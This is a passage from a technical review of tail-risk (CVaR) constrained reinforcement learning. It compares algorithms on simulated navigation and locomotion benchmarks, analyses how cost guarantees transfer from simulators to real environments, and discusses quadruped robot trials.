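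Of the 160 navigation results, 18 pass. But 16 of those 18 policies earned at most a third of the unconstrained reward, and several earned almost nothing. Tail-safe navigation is therefore possible in this simulator, at least at low reward, but it is harder to tell whether a robot can be tail-safe and still earn a useful reward.

### Five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming tried to answer that question by measuring tails directly. They calculated CVaR at α = 0.1 from 100 new episodes of each trained policy, which always took its average action instead of sampling one.

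The experiments began with five standard algorithms that constrain the mean. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to the widely used reinforcement learning algorithms SAC, TRPO and PPO. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, limit how far one update can move the policy. Each row of the table averages one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
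| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
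| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine rows is tail-safe, but the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describes only the CPO row. The other eight also exceed the mean budget, by a factor of about two to three and a half. In those cases the algorithm failed to enforce its own constraint, which doesn't show that the constraint was the wrong one. The highest multiple, 18.2, comes from a single training run.

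Other researchers obtained quite different results from algorithms of the same name. The next table compares reward and mean cost on PointGoal1.

| Algorithm | Tetteh and Fleming | Ji and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | not given | 26.3; cost 48 | not given |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7; cost 47 | 19.0; cost 23 | not given |
| FOCOPS | 25.4; cost 52 | 14.8; cost 33 | not given |
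| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4; cost 48 | not given | 15.0; cost 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2; cost 55 | 12.5; cost 38 | not given |
| CPO | 2.9; cost 19 | 20.5; cost 27 | not given |

Three of the five algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested had almost the same reward and cost as the unconstrained policy of Ji and colleagues, so their constraints seem to have had little effect. Short training is one possible reason, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps and Gao and colleagues trained for ten million on the same task. Whatever the reason, part of the gap between these tail costs and the budget comes from how the algorithms were set up, and better-tuned versions might have had lower tail costs.

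### Stronger constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraint, with 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict the worst violation still to come. In one version, the policy pursues reward only where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and elsewhere it only tries to reduce the danger. "Budget as state" (four runs) follows the Sauté method, in which the policy observes what fraction of its budget is left and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget is used up.

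The tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) keeps an ordinary critic for mean cost but adjusts λ using the costs of the ten most recent training episodes. One version uses their CVaR at α = 0.1, which for ten episodes is the highest single-episode cost. The quantile-critic family (nine runs) also predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action, so it can specifically penalize actions with high tail costs.

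All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming tried only the tail-driven Lagrangian and the quantile critic on PointButton1, where reward was near zero at every setting and CVaR was 8 to 17 times the budget.

A robot that no longer pursues its task can still have a high tail cost, because the cost counts time spent in hazards and a robot stuck in one accumulates cost at every step. Tetteh and Fleming tracked costs within episodes for some of their other navigation policies and found that the worst episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, which fits this explanation. Another possible cause they suggest is that hazards may occupy places the robot needs to pass through, so penalizing danger also penalizes doing the task.

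Tetteh and Fleming's 38 runs provide limited evidence because each configuration was trained only once, and only 17 PointGoal1 policies, including an unconstrained one for reference, went through the standard 100-episode evaluation. For the rest, they had only statistics logged during training. Still, the failure recurred across four quite different mechanisms, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

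### OQ-SAC on eight tasks

To compare task families, Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC, an adaptation of McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC that keeps its quantile critics and optimistic exploration. Each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles, and the policy's penalty is the average of the top four, so training targets the worst quarter of predicted outcomes, while the evaluation uses the worst tenth.

OQ-SAC also fixes λ at a value chosen by hand for each task, so it never compares cost with the budget during training. Strictly speaking, it applies a tail *penalty*, not a tail constraint, and Tetteh and Fleming use the budget of 25 only to judge the finished policy. They adjusted λ during training in one run on Ant, but the final policy had a reward of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 with λ fixed.

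OQ-SAC was compared with two standard algorithms on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. Each table cell shows reward, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.1, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0; 0 | 3,255; 308; 597 | 3,146; 548; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 0.1; 1.0 | 1,164; 70; 97 | 517; 7.5; 18 |
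| Ant | 2,656; 0.9; 0.9 | 2,909; 2.9; 6.1 | 171; 4.1; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 2.4; 10.7 | 1,273; 1.6; 6.8 | 551; 52; 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6; 58; 358 | −0.2; 55; 475 | 5.5; 90; 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2; 99; 397 | −2.6; 45; 245 | 7.0; 71; 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7; 88; 468 | −0.3; 49; 331 | 4.0; 143; 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1; 20; 204 | 0.0; 8; 76 | 0.6; 49; 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four of five runs and narrowly missed in the fifth, with a CVaR of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task, where the lowest CVaR was three times the budget.

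PointPush1 is the clearest real example of a mean cost within budget despite a severe tail. OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 but a CVaR of 204, about the maximum possible for that mean, so almost all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. The ratio of CVaR to mean slightly exceeds its limit of ten only because of rounding. This policy closely resembles the hypothetical 90/10 one, except that its bad episodes had twice the cost and it earned no reward.

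### Did the tail measure make the difference?

An ablation by Tetteh and Fleming, which removed parts of OQ-SAC one at a time, suggests that tail-aware training does not explain the method's success on locomotion. One variant penalised the mean of all 16 predicted quantiles instead of the top four. Another kept the tail penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration. Each table cell gives reward and CVaR over three runs.

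| Variant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868; 0 | 877; 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948; 0 | 1,246; 0.5 |
| No optimistic exploration | 2,908; 0 | 1,162; 5.4 |

The mean-cost variant was tail-safe in every run on both tasks. On Hopper, its average reward was higher than the full method's, although rewards varied widely between runs. Rewards on HalfCheetah are not comparable because the full method had only half as much training. A policy can thus have a safe tail without any tail measure in its training. Tetteh and Fleming draw the same conclusion about individual components, but note that they never removed both components at once.

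Lowering the target of an ordinary mean constraint also made some policies tail-safe. With a training target of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and earned a reward of 1,693. With a target of 5, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were both tail-safe on Hopper and earned rewards of 1,000 and 1,319, respectively. No target that Tetteh and Fleming tried made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. They trained each of these policies only once, so the results don't show how reliably this approach works.

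Mean-constrained algorithms were sometimes tail-safe without a lower cost target. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d with the usual target of 25. On the two tasks where it failed, its mean costs were 308 and 70, so enforcing the mean constraint would have removed much of the problem. Ji and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian policies met that constraint on HalfCheetah. They earned a reward of 3,025 at a mean cost of zero, so the tail cost was also zero in the episodes measured.

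The fixed λ may explain why OQ-SAC was reliable, because every variant in the ablation shared it. On HalfCheetah, λ was 25 and the policy earned about 2.9 per step, so one unit of predicted cost cancelled the reward from almost nine steps. A penalty that large discourages speeding whether it applies to the mean or to the tail. The ablation can't confirm this explanation, since Tetteh and Fleming did not vary how they chose λ.

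The choice of λ also complicates Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of OQ-SAC with WCSAC, which estimates the tail from a Gaussian. WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its CVaR averaged 180 on Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ at 5 for WCSAC, although the original method adjusts it and OQ-SAC used 20 to 30 on these tasks. Their version of WCSAC had an average reward of −683 on Ant, whereas Keswani and colleagues report 2,846 for their own version, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether quantile critics are better than Gaussian ones.

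### Episodes that are both safe and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming explain the split between the two families by looking at individual episodes. In their account, a method can control the tail without losing reward only if the policy often produces episodes that are both within budget and rewarding.

OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all the recorded HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes, and the typical reward in those episodes was above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and highly rewarding.

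Part of this account is true by definition. A CVaR limit implies the matching chance constraint, so every tail-safe policy is within budget at least 90% of the time. If such a policy has a high average reward, most of that reward normally has to come from safe episodes. The account is more useful as a diagnosis, because it separates tasks where safe episodes are rare from tasks where they are common but earn little reward. It does not explain why either happens, and Tetteh and Fleming call it an empirical association.

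They also tested it within navigation by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Reward in those episodes | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

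The tail cost rises with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. Up to eight hazards, safe episodes also become rarer while their reward stays the same, as expected if the account is correct. With 16 hazards, safe episodes are more common again, but their reward is low.

The run with two hazards breaks the trend. It had the highest share of safe episodes, 94 of 100, but a CVaR of 116. For the worst ten episodes to average 116, the six that went over budget must have had an average cost between 177 and 194. This doesn't refute the account, because the safe episodes earned no reward and so fail the other half of the condition. But it shows that the share of safe episodes alone is a poor guide to the tail. Since the same method's reward was about 27 with both fewer and more hazards, the most likely explanation is that this training run went wrong.

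A more serious problem is that no setting was tail-safe, even the one with a single hazard, where 90% of episodes were safe and rewarding. Tetteh and Fleming therefore never observed the tail change from uncontrollable to controllable. The penalty may have been too weak. At λ = 0.06 and a reward of 27 per episode, one unit of predicted cost outweighed the reward from only about two steps, compared with almost nine on HalfCheetah. A larger λ might have made the single-hazard setting, which had a CVaR of 41, tail-safe, but they kept λ fixed throughout this study.

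### Reported successes on PointGoal1

Gao and colleagues report that EVO reached "zero constraint violations" on PointGoal1, while Tetteh and Fleming found that none of the policies they evaluated on the same task was tail-safe. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' claim is about *average* cost. The CPO policies that Tetteh and Fleming measured also had an average cost within the budget, at 19, but their CVaR was 139.

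EVO's published results don't show its tail, and Tetteh and Fleming did not retest it, so its tail on PointGoal1 could be safe or very bad. Running 100 evaluation episodes of a trained policy and sorting them by cost would show which.

The results of McCarthy and colleagues suggest that a robot can navigate with its tail risk moderately well controlled, at least on a modified version of PointGoal1. On this task, the easier of the two they tested, ORAC's CVaR matched the budget and its reward stayed high. The budget was 10 unsafe steps in 400, which is the same 2.5% that the usual budget allows. But the CVaR covered the worst quarter of episodes, so the worst tenth could still average up to 2.5 times the budget.

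There is another hint that the trade-off on PointGoal1 may be less severe than Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest. In Keswani and colleagues' tests on the standard version of the task, WCSAC had a mean cost of 3.2, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 was at most 32 on average, not far above the budget. Its reward was only 5.5, but still well above zero. Every strengthened constraint that Tetteh and Fleming tried on this task still had a CVaR above about 130 when its reward was close to zero.

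### From one task family to another

Tetteh and Fleming trained a new policy for each task, so their study tests whether the method transfers, not whether a trained policy does. OQ-SAC succeeded on three of the four locomotion tasks but on none of the four navigation tasks, which is strong evidence that success on one family does not predict success on the other. The study used only three training runs per task and ten episodes per CVaR estimate, but the resulting error is unlikely to explain navigation tails of 8 to 19 times the budget.

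Algorithm rankings don't carry over well between tasks either. OQ-SAC had a lower CVaR than PPO-Lagrangian on every locomotion task, but a higher one on PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1. Ji and colleagues saw something similar with mean costs. Algorithms that use second-order information about each update, such as CPO, earned less reward than others on the speed-limit tasks but handled navigation better. Even within locomotion, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah, while the reverse was true of WCSAC.

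Settings transfer even less. Tetteh and Fleming used values of λ from 0.06 to 30, a 500-fold range, mainly because locomotion rewards are in the thousands and navigation rewards in the tens. An engineer with a new task would have to search for λ again, with a separate training run and tail check for each candidate.

The formulation did carry over. The same budget, CVaR definition and 100-episode evaluation applied to both families, and they exposed failures that a mean would have hidden.

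It is unclear why the methods fail on navigation tasks, because these differ from the running tasks in several ways. Navigation has random layouts, obstacles between the robot and its goal, and costs that depend on position instead of speed. Two experiments could help separate these causes. One would keep the navigation layout the same in every episode, and the other would change the speed limit between episodes of a running task. If the tail became controllable with a fixed layout, random layouts would be the likely cause. That would be discouraging for uses outside the simulator, where conditions rarely repeat exactly.

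## When does a limit met in training still hold somewhere else?

Tetteh and Fleming trained a new policy for every task. An engineer who trains a robot in a simulator and then puts it to work in a building instead uses the same policy in a new environment. Saying that the cost limit "transfers" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to show than others.

### Four claims about transfer

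The simplest claim is that a trained policy stays within its cost budget in a new environment without further training. Testing this requires running the policy there and recording its costs. The training method doesn't matter for this test, and the result applies only to that policy in that environment.

A stronger claim is that the numerical guarantee transfers, so that a CVaR of at most 25 in the simulator implies some stated limit elsewhere before anyone runs the policy there. Supporting that claim requires a theorem, evidence that the new environment meets its conditions, and a limit that actually held in the simulator. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work on the CVaR of whole episodes had shown no meaningful relation between the constrained problem and the Lagrangian version that the algorithms solve. They prove an exact relation for their own step-level measure, under certain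 conditions.

Another claim is that the algorithm keeps its advantage over its rivals. Supporting this claim requires a new comparison in the new domain, with every algorithm retrained. Earlier comparisons aren't enough, as results for CPPO, an algorithm that limits the CVaR of reward, show. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found that CPPO got more reward than the standard algorithm PPO on all five of their simulated tasks. But when Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained CPPO on a simulated four-legged robot, it was unstable and slow to converge.

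In *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) ran a fuller test of this kind on simulated drones. They retrained every algorithm with the range of control inputs scaled to between 0.35 and 2 times its normal size. Their method, a penalty that steers the drone back towards its intended path, beat plain SAC in all seven combinations of task and range. Three alternatives each fell 65 to 75 points behind the best method in at least one combination.

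The weakest claim is that only the formulation is reusable. It requires people in the new domain to be able to define and measure an episode, a cost, a budget and a tail fraction. Reusing the formulation may help find failures, but it does not guarantee safety.

### From a tail to a changed environment

One exact result supports the claim about the guarantee: the description of CVaR as a worst-case reweighted mean, known as its dual form. In symbols,

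CVaR_α(C) = max over w of E[w · C], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

For each episode, w is the factor by which a changed environment multiplies its probability. The condition E[w] = 1 keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%.

To see why this holds, suppose a simulator produces 1,000 equally likely episodes, each with a probability of 0.1%. With α = 0.1, no episode may become more than ten times as likely, which caps each at 1%. The mean cost is highest when the 100 highest-cost episodes each get 1%, which uses up all the probability. The mean is then the average cost of those 100 episodes, which is the CVaR at α = 0.1.

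If a policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25 in the simulator, its mean cost is at most 25 in any environment where no episode is more than ten times as likely as in the simulator. If training had only limited the mean cost to 25, the same shift could raise it to as much as 250.

The tail itself can still get worse, because the same shift can raise a CVaR of 25 to 250. To keep the tail within budget after a change, training has to limit a smaller tail. If no episode becomes more than k times as likely, then

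CVaR_β after the change ≤ CVaR_(β/k) before it

The proof applies the dual form of CVaR twice. The CVaR at level β after the change is the highest mean obtainable by reweighting the new distribution by a factor of at most 1/β. The new distribution is a reweighting of the old one by at most k, so the combined factor is at most k/β. The highest mean over all reweightings of the old distribution by at most k/β is the old CVaR at level β/k, so the new CVaR can't exceed it.

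To keep CVaR at α = 0.1 within 25 after a tenfold shift, a policy needs a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.01 in the simulator. If a bad episode costs 500, it can occur in at most one in 2,000 simulated episodes, instead of one in 200. The policy doesn't have to have been trained with a tail constraint. For example, if costs are never negative, any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 in the simulator keeps its mean cost within 25 after a tenfold shift.

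Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, applied the same idea to environments that go wrong step by step. They imagine an adversary who can alter the probabilities of what happens next at every step, provided that the factors multiplied along any episode never exceed a total η. They prove that the highest mean cost this adversary can cause is the CVaR at α = 1/η. With η = 10, the adversary could make one event ten times as likely, or two successive events about 3.2 times as likely each, but could not make every step ten times worse. (The planning algorithm in the same paper tracks the current tail fraction, the approach that Hau and colleagues later showed can fail. The result about the adversary doesn't depend on it.)

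### Where the protection runs out

If the probability of a whole episode can rise by at most a factor of ten, and that increase is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each step's probabilities can rise by only 0.23%. If they can rise by 1% at every step, the factor for the whole episode can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Capping even the mean cost in the new setting would then require a limit on cost in the worst 0.005% of simulated episodes.

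Errors don't always compound that badly. Small errors are most dangerous when they affect whether the robot recovers. Suppose a wheel slips, independently, at 50% of steps in the simulator and at 50.5% in reality. The chance of 550 or more slips in a 1,000-step episode rises only from about 0.09% to 0.24%. Now suppose a robot wedged against an obstacle has a 99% chance of staying stuck at each step in the simulator and a 99.99% chance in reality. That is also a relative increase of 1%, but the chance of staying stuck for all 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 90%, the full factor of 21,000.

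The bound also doesn't cover accidents that the simulator never produces, such as a skid on ice when the simulated roads are always dry. It can still hold after a physical change, such as making a robot 1% heavier, even though the robot will then follow paths that the simulator never produced exactly. This is because the bound depends only on the distribution of episode *costs*, so it holds on new paths as long as no level of cost becomes more than k times as likely.

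Nobody can know k before deployment, and test results afterwards give only a lower bound on it. If the mean cost quadruples, for example, k must have been at least four.

The derivation also assumes that the cost function is the same in training and in the new setting. A simulated robot might learn to avoid marked hazards and then drive through a spill that the cost function doesn't include. The problem is worse when a network trained on human judgments computes the cost, as with language models, because the network can score unfamiliar text incorrectly.

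People may also look for the worst cases. If one in 10,000 chatbot conversations goes badly and a user learns how to cause the failure, that user can make it happen every time. The factor is then 10,000, and a limit at α = 0.1 offers very little protection.

### The argument for CPPO

Ying and colleagues reach robustness by another route, which has influenced later work on robots. They bound how much a policy's average reward J can change when the environment does:

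|J_new − J_old| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · ε · (V_max − V_min)

Here ε is the largest amount of probability that the change moves between outcomes at any one step. V_max and V_min are the expected future rewards from the best and worst states. Training can't control ε, so Ying and colleagues try to narrow the gap between V_max and V_min.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, it allows the reward to change by almost twice the gap when 1% of the probability moves at each step. To keep the change below a tenth of the gap, ε would have to be no more than 0.0005.

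CPPO doesn't directly constrain the gap between the best and worst states' values, either. Ying and colleagues aim to raise the worst state's value, which they replace first with the CVaR over starting states and then with the CVaR of total reward, which is easier to measure. These substitutions are reasonable, but limiting the CVaR of total reward doesn't limit the gap. It does little to constrain the values of dangerous states that the policy rarely visits, and it doesn't cap the best state's value. CPPO also keeps resetting its limit during training, based on the worst recent episodes, so the designer never sets a fixed number that could carry over.

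Zeng and Dixit cite this work as showing that "satisfying the constraint yields safety guarantees in perturbed environments". That claim is stronger than the proof supports, and the proof concerns reward, not a separate safety cost.

Ying and colleagues tested the idea by changing the mass of four simulated robots after training. CPPO generally earned more reward than its rivals, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. But it had already earned more at the original mass, with 183 against PPO's 122 on Swimmer, so its lead doesn't show that its performance fell less when the mass changed. The performance of two of the weakest algorithms fell little. Ying and colleagues explain that these had low values in every state and therefore a narrow gap between them, so a policy can be robust in this sense because it performs poorly everywhere.

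Zeng and Dixit provide better evidence about the tail. They added stabilising changes to CPPO and tested the resulting policies in eight simulated settings that changed the dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain from training. The policies achieved nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the baselines. This supports the claim about trained policies, though again only for reward.

### Randomising the simulator

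The most common practical response to the sim-to-real gap is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, for example by drawing a new mass and friction for each episode. The aim, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), is for the real world to fall within the range of training environments. Zeng and Dixit say choosing that range takes substantial manual effort.

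The usual constrained version limits the average cost over all the simulated environments, but a robot is deployed in only one. Suppose half of the simulated floors are dry, with a cost of 0 per episode, and half are slippery, with a cost of 50. The average is 25, but a robot deployed in a building with slippery floors will incur a cost of 50 in every episode.

The dual form of CVaR shows how much stricter the training limit must be. If training uses 100 equally likely environments and the real one matches one of them, that environment's episodes are 100 times as likely in deployment as in training. To keep the mean cost within budget in each environment, training must then limit the CVaR at α = 0.01 over the whole collection. To keep the CVaR at α = 0.1 within budget in each environment, the limit must be at α = 0.001.

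*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was early to combine randomisation with tail risk, using a tail objective on reward. At each update, its algorithm runs the policy once in each of 240 randomised simulators. At first it uses all the episodes, as Greenberg and colleagues later did, so that the agent can learn from success. After that, it learns only from the worst episodes.

They tested one-legged hopping robots over a grid of masses, frictions and other properties.

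| Training | Mean reward | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with typical physics | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Randomised, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Randomised, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Randomised, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% lowered the mean reward by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less, so the protection was weaker further into the tail.

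In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the robot's mass fixed in training but varied it afterwards. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when mass also varied in training. Training on some kinds of variation can therefore help with others, but no theorem gives the size of the benefit.

### Adding a margin for the simulator's errors

Randomisation can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which the most rewarding action leads to a costly state 51% of the time in every simulator and 52% of the time in reality. The budget allows exactly 51%, and the policy uses all of it, so it breaks the limit in reality. Better simulators make the violation smaller but don't remove it, because the policy leaves no margin.

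They also derive how large a margin would be enough:

real mean cost ≤ simulated mean cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

D is the average distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real next state. L is the most that expected future cost can change when the state moves by one unit. Suppose moving a robot by a centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 1, and the simulator is wrong by a millimetre per step. With γ = 0.99, the margin is 9.9, so the mean cost in simulation must be at most 15.1 to meet a budget of 25 in the real world.

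Because this bound uses distance instead of likelihood, it can cover paths that never occurred in the simulator. However, it limits only the mean, and it is useless near a sharp danger such as the top of a staircase, where moving a centimetre can change the cost enormously.

L and D are unknown without data from the real system, so SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among several randomised simulators. At each step, it predicts the next state with each simulator and adds a penalty to the cost proportional to how much the predictions differ. The policy learns to avoid situations where differences in physics most affect the next state. As and colleagues prove that the real mean cost stays within budget if the penalty is at least as large as the true margin, but an engineer can't verify that condition from simulation alone, because the predictions of simulators that share a mistake will agree.

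In six tasks where the training and test simulators differed, SPiDR met the limit every time and ordinary randomisation never did. As and colleagues saw the same contrast on two physical robots.

### Planning for the worst environment in a set

A robust constrained Markov decision process builds the worst case into the problem itself. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains every set of transition probabilities considered plausible, and looks for the policy that will

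maximise min over P in U of E_P[R] subject to max over P in U of E_P[C] ≤ d

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives this definition for any number of constraints. A policy that satisfies it keeps the mean cost within budget in every environment in the set, but the guarantee doesn't extend to environments outside the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests building the set from the environments consistent with past data, which is harder for a robot that has only been run in simulation.

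*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that these problems are also NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even without cost constraints, so no known method solves all of them quickly. The usual simplification, called rectangularity, lets the adversary choose the worst transition probabilities separately in each state. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative, because the worst can then happen at every step. Rectangularity corresponds to nested risk, whereas they give the adversary a single budget for the whole episode, which corresponds to static CVaR.

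Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a policy to copy an expert under uncertain conditions and adds a CVaR constraint on entering unsafe areas. The constraint takes effect only when copying the expert would break the limit, typically because conditions have changed since the demonstrations.

### The price of caution

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) compares several of these responses on a navigation task and a simulated driving task. It tests every trained policy in 64 new simulated environments. The table gives mean costs in training and in the new environments, and the reward in the new ones.

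| Method | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (budget 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 9.7, then 29.6 | 91 | 19.3, then 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6, then 35.9 | 83 | 15.4, then 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training | 9.8, then 24.1 | 13 | 21.0, then 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 10.0, then 11.2 | 43 | 15.6, then 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5, then 8.9 | 50 | 14.0, then 16.8 | 365 |

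Nearly every policy met its budget in training, but most then exceeded it elsewhere. With domain randomisation, the navigation cost rose by a factor of 3.7, so some levels of cost must have become at least 3.7 times as likely. The two methods with low navigation costs earned about half as much reward as the policy trained in one simulator, and Han and Feng report that SPiDR sometimes stopped the robot to avoid further cost. On their own tasks, As and colleagues found a much smaller loss of reward, so how much reward caution sacrifices seems to depend heavily on the task.

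Robust training did badly on navigation in both respects. The policy had trained against disturbed sensor readings, but the new environments probably differed in other ways. A policy can therefore perform worse because of its caution and still gain little safety if the designer anticipates the wrong disturbance.

Han and Feng's own method is most cautious at the start. A network infers the properties of the new environment from the robot's experience there. At first the policy chooses actions by the upper tail of predicted cost. As the inference improves, it includes more of the distribution, moving towards the overall average. Without the cautious start, the cost exceeded the budget early on and fell only as data came in. The method uses tail risk as the dual form suggests, to guard against not knowing the environment. However, the supporting theorem assumes that the real environment lies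 within the range of the randomised training environments.

The published costs are averages, so they don't show how high costs were in the tail. With a mean of 8.9, the CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 89, almost nine times the budget.

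## Have tail constraints worked on physical robots?

On several physical robots, policies trained to account for tail risk have handled difficult terrain better than ordinary policies. But none of the hardware studies below shows that the worst episodes stayed within a preset limit. Three set no such limit, and another limited only the average cost. The one study with a fixed CVaR limit on a safety cost did not report the costs of its physical trials.

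### A family of policies for the Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit trained six policies to make a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, walk at a commanded speed. Five had a CVaR constraint, with α from 0.05 to 0.75, and the sixth used ordinary PPO. The constraint applies to the total reward, and there is no separate safety cost. The reward mainly measures how well the robot follows commands, with small penalties for tilting, high torque and abrupt movements. A policy can therefore improve its tail by tracking speed more accurately, as well as by falling less.

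As in CPPO, the limit moves during training, which leaves no fixed number to check on the robot. At each update it becomes

new limit = 0.7 × old limit + 0.3 × current VaR

For reward, VaR is never lower than CVaR, so the limit tends to stay slightly above the CVaR. If the old limit is 100, the VaR 110 and the CVaR 90, the new limit is 103 and the CVaR falls 13 short of it. Zeng and Dixit chose this rule to keep the constraint active, so that it pushes the tail upwards throughout training, much as a tail objective would.

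In simulation, the α = 0.05 policy nearly doubled PPO's performance in only two of the eight test settings, one with drifting errors in the velocity readings and one with joint commands delayed by 0.05 seconds. Its advantage was smaller on rough ground and under random pushes. The α = 0.25 policy did best with altered friction and with outdated sensor readings, while PPO did best on a slope and with altered joint gains.

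On the physical robot, Zeng and Dixit compared three policies on flat ground, on a ramp, and on turf with soft 11 cm soccer cones hidden underneath. A trial on the turf succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. Each table cell gives the success rate and the reward per second.

| Surface | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%; 1.05 | 100%; 1.31 | 100%; 1.35 |
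| Ramp | 55%; 0.95 | 70%; 1.32 | 30%; 1.18 |
| Turf with cones | 85%; 1.01 | 60%; 1.14 | 55%; 1.09 |

Both constrained policies succeeded more often than PPO on the two difficult surfaces. The evidence is strongest for the α = 0.25 policy on the ramp, where the difference was 40 percentage points. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface, which gives each of the rates below 100% a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the 5-point difference between α = 0.25 and PPO on the turf means little. (Rates of 30% and 70% are impossible with 15 trials. All the rates would fit 20.)

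The success rate is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a robot that stops and one that falls both count as failures. The α = 0.05 policy was unable to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, so at most 15% can have ended in another kind of failure, such as a fall. PPO tended to lose its balance after unexpected contact. If stopping is harmless, the most cautious policy may have been the safest on the ramp despite its lower success rate.

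### What the bandit contributed

No single policy was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit added a way to choose among the three on the robot. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the payoff, and gradually favours the better ones. Here each option is a policy, which runs for ten control steps, or a fifth of a second. The bandit then picks the policy with the highest score:

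score = m + √(2vL/n) + 3RL/n

For each policy, m is the average reward so far, v is the variance of the rewards, and n is the number of times the policy has run. R is the range of possible rewards, and L grows slowly over time. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty, so a policy that has rarely run gets another chance even if its first results were poor.

None of the reported gain over PPO is due to the bandit, because each policy ran alone in both the simulated comparison and the table above. Zeng and Dixit tested the bandit separately, in seven trials per surface. Within about two minutes, it had settled on the policy with the highest reward for each surface, which was PPO on flat ground and α = 0.25 on the ramp.

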